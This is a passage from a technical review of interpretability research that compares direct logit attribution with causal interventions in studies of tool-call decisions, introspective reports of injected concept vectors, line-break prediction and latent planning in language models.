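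The next measurement was the projection of the residual stream at the last position onto the vector. The difference in this projection between execution and analysis prompts stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and rises sharply in layers 20 to 23. MLPs contribute 77.7% of what those layers write along the vector, and attention heads contribute the rest.

The team used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into features, and scored each feature against the tool-call vector instead of the call token:

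$$\kappa = \left(\bar f_{\text{exec}} - \bar f_{\text{analysis}}\right)\; d \cdot \hat\mu$$

Here $\bar f$ is the feature's average activation on each kind of prompt, $d$ is its decoder direction and $\hat\mu$ is the tool-call vector scaled to length one. The score is calculated like a direct score, except that $\hat\mu$ replaces the token's unembedding vector and there is no output normalisation. It measures how much the feature contributes to the difference between the two streams at layer 24. It does not measure whether that difference affects the action, but the interventions on the vector had already settled that.

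A feature can have a positive $\kappa$ even if it always pushes against calling. For example, a feature might have an average activation of 2 on execution prompts and 10 on analysis prompts, and a decoder direction whose dot product with $\hat\mu$ is −0.5. It writes −1 along the vector on execution prompts and −5 on analysis prompts, so its score is (2 − 10) × (−0.5) = +4. The score is positive because the feature pushes harder against calling on analysis prompts, which widens the gap. Telling such a suppressor from a feature that promotes calls also requires the sign of the dot product.

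Gong and colleagues summed the magnitudes of the scores separately for features more active on analysis prompts and features more active on execution prompts.

| Layer | More active on analysis prompts | More active on execution prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 21 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 22 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 5.98 | 1.43 | 4.18 |

Over the four layers, the first group contributes about twice as much as the second. The labelled family that contributes most contains 115 features that the team associates with requests not to carry anything out. Of these, 102 are more active on analysis prompts and write against the vector. The vector therefore consists largely of suppression that is weaker on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. The researchers compare this to refusal in chat models, which Arditi and colleagues had also traced to a single direction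 in the residual stream.

One of these features, in layer 23, is most active on prompts with "Discuss" and "Explore". Projecting its decoder direction onto the vocabulary gives words such as "nowhere", "none", "neither" and "nothing". These words fit the idea that no tool is needed, but someone who saw only the list would probably think the feature represents negation in general.

To check that suppressor features affect the decision, the team zeroed the contributions of the five with the largest training scores among those that are more active on analysis prompts and write against the vector. The call rate on 200 analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When the team instead removed random suppressors from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%. The five features come from a dictionary of 655,360, and removing them closed only 8.8% of the gap along the vector. Some analysis prompts must therefore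 be close to the point where the model would call a tool.

In a broader experiment, the team tested whether the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 affect the decision through the vector. On each prompt, they replaced the outputs of all four MLPs with those from the paired prompt. At layer 24, they then restored either the residual stream's original component along the vector or everything except that component.

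| Condition | Calls on execution prompts | Calls on analysis prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 100% | 3.0% |
| MLP outputs swapped | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Swapped, component along the vector restored | 100% | 0.0% |
| Swapped, everything else restored | 58.0% | 99.5% |

Restoring one component alone reversed the effect of the swap, which is strong evidence that these MLPs affect the decision through the vector. The decision must also depend on the rest of the stream, because on execution prompts the stream had the same component along the vector in the second and fourth rows, but the call rates were 93.0% and 58.0%.

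### From the vector to the call token

Gong and colleagues don't report the projection of the tool-call vector onto the call token, but their logit-lens results give a rough estimate of it. The vector's direct score is approximately the average difference in the lens's call logit between execution and analysis prompts at the input to layer 24.

This difference is 7.09 logits at the end of the model. It first reaches a tenth of that value after layer 25, so it must be below about 0.7 logits at the input to layer 24. Adding the vector there raises the final call logit by 7.39, so roughly nine-tenths of the effect must come through layers 24 to 35. This estimate is approximate because the lens normalises by the size of the stream at layer 24, and the final stream may have a different size.

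The team used DLA to look for the components that turn the vector into support for the call token, and identified three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33. On execution prompts, these heads attend more to the call template, attend less to the role instructions, and write more strongly towards the call token.

Adding the vector on analysis prompts also raised the direct score of the layer-29 head from 1.43 to 6.91, close to its 6.99 on execution prompts. The other two heads recovered to a similar degree.

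The team then tested heads by replacing one head's output on analysis prompts with its output on the paired execution prompt. Without any patch, the model called a tool on 3.6% of these analysis prompts. In the table, L25H6 means head 6 in layer 25, and the last three rows are the heads that DLA identified.

| Head | Direct score, execution minus analysis | Change in call logit after patching | Calls after patching |
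|---|---|---|---|
| L25H6 | 0.06 | +1.28 | 40.4% |
| L28H3 | 0.26 | +1.38 | 36.1% |
| L29H9 | 4.15 | +1.34 | 21.3% |
| L33H29 | 7.91 | +0.62 | 8.5% |
| L33H11 | 3.32 | −0.39 | 2.4% |

The two heads that change the decision most have almost no direct score. They act through later layers, as the attention output does in the abort models. L33H29 has the largest direct score but hardly changes the decision.

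The score for L33H29 is larger than the 7.09-logit difference between the two kinds of prompt, so other components must contribute in the opposite direction. Patching the head raises the logit by only 0.62. If the two measurements are on the same scale, some combination of the layer-33 MLP, layers 34 and 35 and a change in the final normalisation must offset about 7 logits of the head's direct contribution. But the patch changes only one head, which may have a larger effect when other components also have their execution values.

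Several MLPs also have large effects. Patching the layer-34 MLP brought the call rate to 53.3%, while patching those in layers 27 and 25 brought it to 52.3% and 44.8%. Looking more closely at the layer-34 MLP, Gong and colleagues found a transcoder feature, F109925, that is most active at boundaries in tool descriptions and whose decoder direction points towards the call token.

| Measurement for F109925 | Execution prompts | Analysis prompts | Analysis prompts with the vector added |
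|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 124.43 | 67.63 | 126.00 |
| Write towards the call token | 6.17 | 3.35 | 6.25 |

The second row is the activation multiplied by the decoder's projection onto the call token's unembedding direction. It omits the normalisation scale, so the figures are useful for comparing the three conditions but aren't necessarily in logits.

Setting the feature to its execution value on analysis prompts raised the call rate to 37.0%. Doing the same with a control feature gave 6.5%, and patching the whole layer-34 MLP gave 41.0% on the same prompts. This one feature therefore accounts for most of the effect of patching the MLP. Only layer 35 comes afterwards, so the feature has few ways to affect the output indirectly.

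But F109925 is only part of the readout, since adding the vector at layer 24 produced calls on all of these prompts. The feature also writes towards the call token on analysis prompts, where the model nearly always produces text.

Direct scores alone would have given a misleading account of this decision. They point to late heads that attend to the call template and a feature that responds to the format of tool descriptions. The features that distinguish "Explore" from "Save" are in layers 20 to 23 and affect the call token mainly through later layers. The direct score is most useful here for finding the last step, after patching has located the state that controls the action.

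Even the last steps involve much of the network. An automated method ranked the connections between components and kept only the most important ones. The reduced model recovered none of the difference between execution and analysis prompts with 2,000 connections, and 81% of it with 100,000 connections among 1,075 components.

### How far the result extends

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs where the verb changed the first token, so the 0% and 100% baselines result from this screening. The outcome is also binary, so the experiments don't measure whether the model chooses the right tool, fills in valid arguments or completes the task. They also exclude the Qwen3-8B mode that reasons in text before acting, where the first token is no longer the decision.

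The team repeated the main experiments on six other models, fitting a separate vector for each. The first three numeric columns show how often the vector changed the decision outside the original prompts. The last column compares features more active on analysis prompts with those more active on execution prompts, as in the layer table above.

| Model | New domains | τ²-Bench | Requests without an action verb | Analysis-to-execution ratio |
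|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 72.2% | 100% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 53.3% | 93.1% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80.2% | 100% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0% | 70.3% | 35.5% | 2.11 |

The ratio is above 1 in every model, but only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. Transfer is less consistent. For Qwen3.5-4B, removing its vector suppressed 88.4% of calls, but adding it induced calls on only 7.5% of text turns. The 47.9% for that model is the average of these two results.

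The fourth column covers requests such as "I haven't gotten to ... yet" and measures only how often removing the vector suppresses a call. Some of these results need a better control. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at 1.5 times the usual length suppressed 73.8% of the calls, so part of the 100% suppression could come from disturbing the residual stream.

### Needing a tool and calling one

The tool-call vector represents what the model is about to do, which is separate from whether it needs a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured tool need and tool use in Qwen3-8B and several other models. They counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice on 41.7% of arithmetic problems, mostly by calling a calculator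 it didn't need.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular at the last token in the late layers. Steering the model along the call probe's direction, at the best of several strengths, corrected 94.5% of its unnecessary calls on arithmetic and all of its missed ones.

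The researchers concluded that most errors arise between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it. The angle between the probes is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The model may not use the need probe's direction, so the angle doesn't measure how much the representation of need raises the call token's logit. The probe was also trained to predict need, so it will tend to agree with the need labels, and most of the remaining errors will then appear to come from the action step. The researchers describe the result for the need probe as correlational.

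Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, tested the link from need to action more directly. A probe at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-1.5B almost perfectly separated prompts that needed a tool from those that didn't, yet the model called a tool on only 11.5% of the test prompts that needed one. Adding one unit of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the layer 18 activations raised the logit for starting a call by 0.84, and subtracting it lowered the logit by 0.94. A random direction changed the logit by only −0.05.

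The need direction therefore has a weak total effect on the call token in that model. A stronger method combined several such directions and used a probe to decide when to apply them. It raised the share of needed calls that the model made to 35.4%.

Other information about tools can spread through a model without changing the call. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) patched Qwen3-32B's representation of which tool calls depend on which others. The patch changed what a probe read from later activations, but not the model's tool call.

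Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used SAE features to predict whether a tool was needed at each step of a multi-step task. They ran the saved activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B through SAEs and trained a linear probe on the resulting features. The labels came from the correct next action in the dataset, which could differ from what the model did. Accuracy on held-out steps was 75.3% for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the SAE version because it shows which features contribute to a warning.

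Tatsat and Shater also ablated features, but differently from the experiments on Qwen3-8B. They set the probe's top features to zero in the SAE's output and reran the probe, but never ran the language model with those features removed. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 changed it on 1 of 10. Because the probe is a weighted sum, its new output can be calculated from its weights and the feature activations alone. Tatsat and Shater say that the test concerns their monitor, not the model's decision to call a tool, and they leave interventions during generation to future work.

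Their results suggest that the probe can often detect the need for a tool even when the model fails to call one. GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe detected the need in about 75.5% of those cases, compared with 74.0% of all held-out steps that required a tool. The similar rates suggest that the probe picks up something about the task that is present to about the same degree whether or not the model calls a tool.

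## Reports of injected thoughts in Gemma 3 27B

Researchers can also use direct scores to choose which features to test. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether someone had tampered with its activations, and scored its features by how much each one directly favoured "Yes" over "No". Intervening on the 200 features that most favoured "No" had a large effect on the answer, but intervening on the 200 that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect.

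### The experiment

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the method and tested Claude models with it in 2025. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The "thought" is a steering vector for a concept such as bread. To make one, the team recorded the residual stream at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. In an injected run, they added four times this vector $v_c$ to the stream at layer 37:

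$$h \leftarrow h + 4\,v_c$$

A clean run uses the same prompt with no vector added, so the text does not indicate which kind of run it is.

Another language model judged the answers, counting a detection when an answer coherently claimed to notice an injected thought. Across 500 concepts with 100 trials each, the average detection rate was 38.2%. It was 100% for garlic and 0% for silk and mirrors. Gemma never claimed a detection in runs without an injection, but this depended on the trial number in the prompt. The team numbered the trials from 1 to 10 and found that some higher numbers caused false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report an injected thought about apples.

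Macar and colleagues focused on detection because naming the concept is less surprising. A vector for bread can raise the logit of "bread" directly, but it has no obvious connection to "Yes". To answer correctly, the model has to choose between "Yes" and "No" based on whether an out-of-place vector is present.

### Opposite results for "No" and "Yes" features

The team used transcoders for the MLPs in layers 38 to 61 and scored each feature at the last token of the prompt:

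$$\text{score} = f\; d \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

This is the direct score on the difference between two tokens, without the final normalisation.

To change a feature's activation from $F$ to a target $T$, the team added $(T-F)\,d$ to the MLP's output. They did this in two ways:

- **Resetting** gives the feature its clean activation during an injected run.
- **Patching** gives the feature its injected activation during a clean run.

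They tested both groups of features on 100 randomly chosen concepts.

| Intervention | 200 features that most promote "No" | 200 features that most promote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reset in injected runs | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | No meaningful change |
| Patch into clean runs | Detection rises to at most 25.1% | Detection stays near zero |

Resetting the "No" features eliminated about three-quarters of the detections but didn't simply erase the injected concept. When given the start of an answer that claimed a detection, the model still completed it with the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset.

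Resetting features that promote "No" makes the model answer "No" more often because injection normally suppresses these features and the reset restores them. Suppose each unit of a feature's activation lowers the "Yes" minus "No" logit difference by 0.01. If its activation is 400 in a clean run and 100 in an injected run, its direct score is −4 in the clean run and −1 in the injected run. Injection therefore moves the difference 3 logits towards "Yes" by suppressing the feature. Resetting the feature reverses this shift, which divides the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 20.

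The paper calls this reset an ablation, but setting the feature to zero would have the opposite direct effect. In the example, zeroing the feature would remove the remaining −1 and make "Yes" more likely. Tool calls in Qwen3-8B also depended partly on how strongly some features suppressed them.

The "No" features selected by direct score do, as a group, affect the answer. But the interventions measure the total effect, and the features are in layers 45 to 61, so some of that effect may be indirect.

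### The strongest "No" feature and what suppresses it

The top-ranked "No" feature is L45 F9959 (feature 9959 in the layer 45 transcoder). In ordinary text, it is active just before or within emphatic refusals such as "say no" and "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it is most active without injection. Its activation falls as the injected vector gets larger, whether the team adds or subtracts the vector, so a graph of activation against strength is an upside-down V.

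This feature's activation has a correlation of −0.851 with the size of the injection but only −0.228 with detection, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection. Its layer matters more, since replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from clean runs lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer tested.

A transcoder feature can't produce the upside-down V from the injected vector alone. The feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and the vector's direct effect on that sum either only rises or only falls as the strength goes from negative to positive. So something between the injection and the feature must respond to changes in both directions.

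Macar and colleagues proposed that many earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, together suppress the "No" features. Each becomes more active when the residual stream moves in that feature's preferred direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to the vector for granite. Others, such as features for interjections and informal transitions, respond to many concepts.

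To find carriers, the team looked for features whose activation rises with injection strength and correlates with both detection and naming the concept. They also required the following dot product to be negative:

$$d_{\text{carrier}} \cdot e_{\text{No}} < 0$$

Here $e_{\text{No}}$ is the encoder vector of a "No" feature. The calculation resembles a direct score, but its target is the input of another feature instead of an output token. A negative value means the carrier lowers the "No" feature's activation.

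For six example concepts, resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the activation of L45 F9959, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% also raised it substantially, while resetting control features with weak connections to it had little effect on it. This happened both for trees, which the model detected 97% of the time, and for monuments, which it never detected. Two other "No" features showed the same pattern.

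Normalisation may also contribute to the upside-down V. Adding a large enough vector in any direction increases the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation before the MLP shrinks the stream's other components. But this wouldn't explain why resetting the carriers has such a large effect on L45 F9959.

The carriers affect the answer even though the team didn't choose them by direct score. Their effect through a "No" feature is approximately

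$$f_{\text{carrier}}\;(d_{\text{carrier}} \cdot e_{\text{No}})\;\big(d_{\text{No}} \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\big)$$

Both terms in brackets are negative, so their product is positive. In the earlier example, carriers that reduce the "No" feature's activation from 400 to 100 add 3 logits in favour of "Yes", even if none of them directly affects either token's logit.

Each carrier has little influence by itself. Resetting about 441,000 of them, roughly 7% of the transcoder features in those layers, lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Patching all of them into clean runs produced a detection rate of only about 10.5%. Resetting so many features also undoes part of the injection, since the rate of correct naming fell from 57.7% to 38.3%. The rise in L45 F9959 after resetting the top 5% is therefore better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the fall in detection.

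### What the null result for "Yes" features shows

The 200 "Yes" features have the highest direct scores in favour of "Yes", but the changes that injection causes in them are neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. Resetting these features in injected runs is the more informative of the two tests, because detection starts near 40% there and even a moderate change in the logits should alter the rate. In clean runs, "No" may lead by so much that patching the features raises the logit of "Yes" without changing any answers.

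One possible explanation is how the team selected the features. The score measures how much a feature contributes, while the interventions test how much that contribution changes with injection. A feature that adds 3 logits both with and without injection would rank highly, but resetting or patching it would have no effect. Gong and colleagues' score for tool-call features avoids this problem because it uses the difference in activation between two kinds of prompt. Setting the "Yes" features to zero would test whether detection depends on their constant contribution.

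The choice of "Yes" as the target token may matter too. In the paper's examples, all three denials begin with "No", but the three detections begin with "Oh", "Okay" and "I". If this is typical, features that promote "Yes" as the first token have limited influence over whether the model reports a detection, and features that promote "No" have much more.

Redundancy is another possibility. Other features, attention heads or the part of the MLP output that the transcoders miss could supply enough support for "Yes" without these 200 features. Later layers could also compensate when the team resets the features, as they do in some other ablation experiments.

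Finally, the features may be active alongside detection without causing it. Several respond to surprised interjections and emphatic transitions in informal text, and the model often reports detection in an excited tone. Injection may activate these features through a separate route from the one that determines the answer. They would then have high direct scores and correlate with detection, but changing them would have no effect.

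The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tests only one group of features, chosen by one score, so something else that promotes "Yes" could still matter.

### "Yes" inside the network and "No" in the answer

A model can also build up strong support for "Yes" and then lose it before the output. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked about the injection, so the model could detect it only through information stored from the earlier tokens.

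With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a difference that sampled answers would almost never reveal. But the logit lens showed a signal in the intermediate layers, starting at around layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% in injected runs. The signal then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states also raised the probability of "yes", to 39.9% in injected runs but only 0.8% in clean ones.

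The logit-lens result suggests that components up to about layer 60 together push the output towards "yes", and that the last few layers push strongly against it. If so, direct scores for the earlier components would overstate their effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't intervene on the last layers, so it is unclear which components remove the signal. Gemma's "No" features are a plausible counterpart to those components, but the researchers haven't tested whether Qwen has similar features.

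### Does injection simply favour "Yes"?

Gemma could report injected thoughts without detecting them if disturbing a model's activations makes it more likely to answer "Yes" to any question it would normally answer "No". Victor Godet raised this concern in 2025 after finding that injection shifted Mistral-22B's logits by a similar amount for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

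The lack of detections in clean runs doesn't answer this objection, because the proposed bias appears only when there is an injection. The mechanism in Gemma makes the objection more plausible, because injection suppresses features that are active before "no" in ordinary text, and a general bias towards "Yes" might work this way.

Macar and colleagues tested a simple version of the objection, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "Yes". If there were only one such direction, a vector and its opposite couldn't both cause detection. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, injecting the difference between the two vectors caused detection regardless of which was subtracted from the other.

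Each concept vector can be split into a part along the direction that best separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one, and a remainder. Swapping a detected concept's part along this direction with that of an undetected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. Detection therefore depends on more than one direction. The concept vector's largest projection onto any output token was almost unrelated to detection, with a correlation of 0.087.

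These results rule out a bias that acts along one direction, but they don't rule out one in which any large disturbance weakens "No". Unrelated questions test this second possibility better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B twenty such questions during injection. On most of the questions they normally answered "No", the models almost never switched to "Yes".

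The result was less clear when the question resembled the original experiment. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model, described in a transcript, had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said "Yes" as often about the other model as about itself. They then chose a layer and strength where it said "Yes" much more often about itself. Even there, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen does have a bias toward "Yes", but the bias doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting, because Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than it accepted either of these claims.

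Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar limit. Injection barely changed the model's responses to questions with clear answers, but with some prompts it changed responses to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than responses to the question about injection. Replacing the concept vector with random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

Another way to avoid the problem of a general preference for "Yes" is to ask a question without a yes-or-no answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66% across three smaller models, where chance is 10%. They had selected concepts that worked well, but random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below chance.

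Zou and colleagues also found groups of 32 attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position at all. In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, removing whole attention layers one at a time had little effect. The models and tasks differ, and Zou and colleagues searched for heads that work together across several layers. They also criticise the Gemma study for relying on transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation, and for choosing components by their attribution scores.

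Information about the position of an injected thought can be present well before the answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2. In the next layer, every head's attention always increased most to that sentence. In layers 20 to 31, this was true only 37% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance.

Even an accurate report may show only that the model detects something unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no direct change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest that the signal carries little information about the concept. When Qwen detected an injection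 but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. This fits the account of Gemma, in which different concepts act through the same "No" features.

### Conflicting results in Llama 3.1 405B

One independent attempt to reproduce the effect in Llama 3.1 405B found no successes in 400 injected trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection, named the concept, did so immediately and remained coherent. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones made the model repeat the concept in nonsensical text.

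Lederman and Mahowald did find detection in the same model, with no false positives in 50 clean trials. The detection rate fell from 31.7% when they injected at layer 30 to 4.3% at layer 70. The failed replication used layers 70 to 100 of 126, mostly where Lederman and Mahowald also found little. It also used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and required the model to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's rate of correct naming was as low as 0.7% at layer 80, so no successes in 400 trials there would not be very surprising. The negative result shows that the effect is fragile in this model, but it doesn't contradict the positive results at earlier layers.

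## Line breaks and planned words

When a language model continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a court ruling, it has to determine before each word whether that word fits on the line and, if it doesn't, output a newline token. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model must compute both the current line's length and the maximum line length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this decision through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

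In the main example, a line can hold 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop. Adding it would bring the line to 52, so the model should break the line before the word. Claude gives the newline token a probability of 0.79.

### From character count to newline

The team broke the model's activations into features and drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how strongly each feature directly affects other features and the output tokens. An arrow ending at an output token corresponds to a direct score.

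| What the feature represents | Where it is active | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far on this line | Early layers, current token | Boundary heads |
| Width of earlier lines | Newline tokens | Boundary heads |
| Characters remaining | A third of the way through the model | Break predictors and suppressors |
| The likely next word | Current token | Break predictors and suppressors |
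| Next word won't fit (break predictor) | Late layers | Raises the newline token |
| Next word only just fits (break suppressor) | Late layers | Lowers the newline token |

Ten features cover the character count, each active over its own range. On the last word before the line break, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active, and their relative strengths narrowed down the count.

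Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the count with the line width. Their weights rotate the representation of the count so that it lines up with that of a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. One head alone would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number left.

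In this account, only the break predictors and suppressors directly affect the newline token's logit. The earlier features couldn't determine the break that way, because the right choice depends on more than any one of them represents. At 42 characters, a line should break if the limit is 45 but not if it is 100. Even with eight characters remaining, it should break before "aluminum" but not before "tin". The width features have no direct score here because they are active only on earlier newline tokens.

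A break predictor has the strongest influence on the newline token in the graph. Its two largest inputs are features for saying "aluminum" and for the approaching boundary. It raises the logit of the newline token and lowers that of "aluminum". Some break predictors and suppressors also lower the logits of long tokens in general. This helps when the model's prediction of the next word is wrong, since any word that comes next instead of a newline must be short enough to fit.

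This last comparison is easier than the one in the abort task, where adding up separate evidence about two nodes could not identify a missing edge. Here the model only has to subtract the length of the next word from the space left. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can separate breaks from non-breaks. On real text, such a plane would rank a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. The output stage could therefore do much of the comparison by adding direct contributions, although Claude also has features that make the comparison beforehand.

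### Changing the count

To test the early features, the team found the six dimensions that capture 95% of the variation in average activation across character counts. Removing these dimensions at a single early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. At three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one:

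$$a \leftarrow a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

A matching change to the word before kept the two counts consistent. A change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The same two tests worked on the estimate of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions. Features several steps away from the newline token can therefore control whether the model outputs it.

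Another test changed only the input text. The heads that count characters normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to the marker, which disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the newline's probability only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from these heads tended to lower it more. Because the network ran normally in this test, the result can't come from unnatural activations.

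### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The line-break decision and the choice between "a" and "an" both depend on a word that the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on the noun, at least roughly, to get the article right. The largest model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

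At the word "is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active transcoder features for "accountant". They could favour "an" directly or through later features. To find out which, Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero where the model had been right, and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. On prompts that needed "an", zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely.

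They then repeated both changes with all other features frozen, leaving only the direct effect. Setting the features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore influence the article mostly through later features for "a" and "an".

A direct score for "accountant" would be misleading in a different way. Many of these features do promote that word, but at "is" the score measures how much they raise the chance of "accountant" as the next token. The sentence needs an article there, so if the model did output "accountant" next, the result would be "Someone who handles financial records is accountant".

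### A direct score belongs to one position

A direct score concerns only the token right after the position where the feature is active. This limit matters most when a feature represents a word that the model will write several tokens later.

In the best-known example, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line ended in "habit" and the words leading up to it changed too.

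At the newline, a "rabbit" feature may score highly for "rabbit" but close to zero for "His", the next word. Once the model has written "starving", the newline activation has no direct score for the next token. Scoring features only against the next token would therefore miss the plan at both positions.

### Separating future tokens from the next one

A feature's high score for a token other than the next one can still show what the feature represents. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used this to search for plans in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They took SAE features that help produce the next token and projected each feature's decoder direction through the unembedding, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. They treated a feature as a candidate for planning if one of its highest-ranked tokens appeared later in the model's answer.

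The projection alone doesn't count as evidence of a plan. The team also subtracted a multiple of the candidate's decoder direction from the residual stream and let the model write the answer again. They called it planning only if

1. the next token changed,
2. at least one token between it and the planned token changed, and
3. the planned token disappeared from the answer.

A case counted as improvisation if a feature for a later word had an effect only immediately before that word. A case remained undecided if the planned word was already in the prompt or if the steered text became nonsense.

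Nainani and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B with the carrot couplet. The model finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no features met the conditions for planning. Features that raise the logit for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model can rhyme without choosing the rhyme in advance.

On 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second item, which Python does with an expression ending in `x[1]`. A feature that promotes "1" is active before the model writes the comma that introduces this expression. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the program no longer sorted by the second item. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning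 tasks.

Both parts of the method can miss plans. A feature that represents "something that rhymes with grab it" may not project onto any particular word, so the projection would miss it. The first steering condition excludes plans that affect only tokens after the next one. The method may also produce false positives. The researchers found some features that passed both tests although only one of their top ten tokens was related to the task. A common token such as "1" or "2" could land in a top ten by chance, and a large enough subtraction may change the program for unrelated reasons. The 13 cases are therefore better evidence about those particular features than about how often the model plans.

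### The replication in smaller open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same model. Jacopin tried it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

In one prompt, Gemma has to finish the fourth line of a poem whose third line ends in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected a feature for "around", trying every token position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. The effect was largest at the last position in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and replacement rhyme. But it was usually tiny, with the replacement word reaching a probability of at least 10%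 in only 9 combinations and staying below one in a million in 98.

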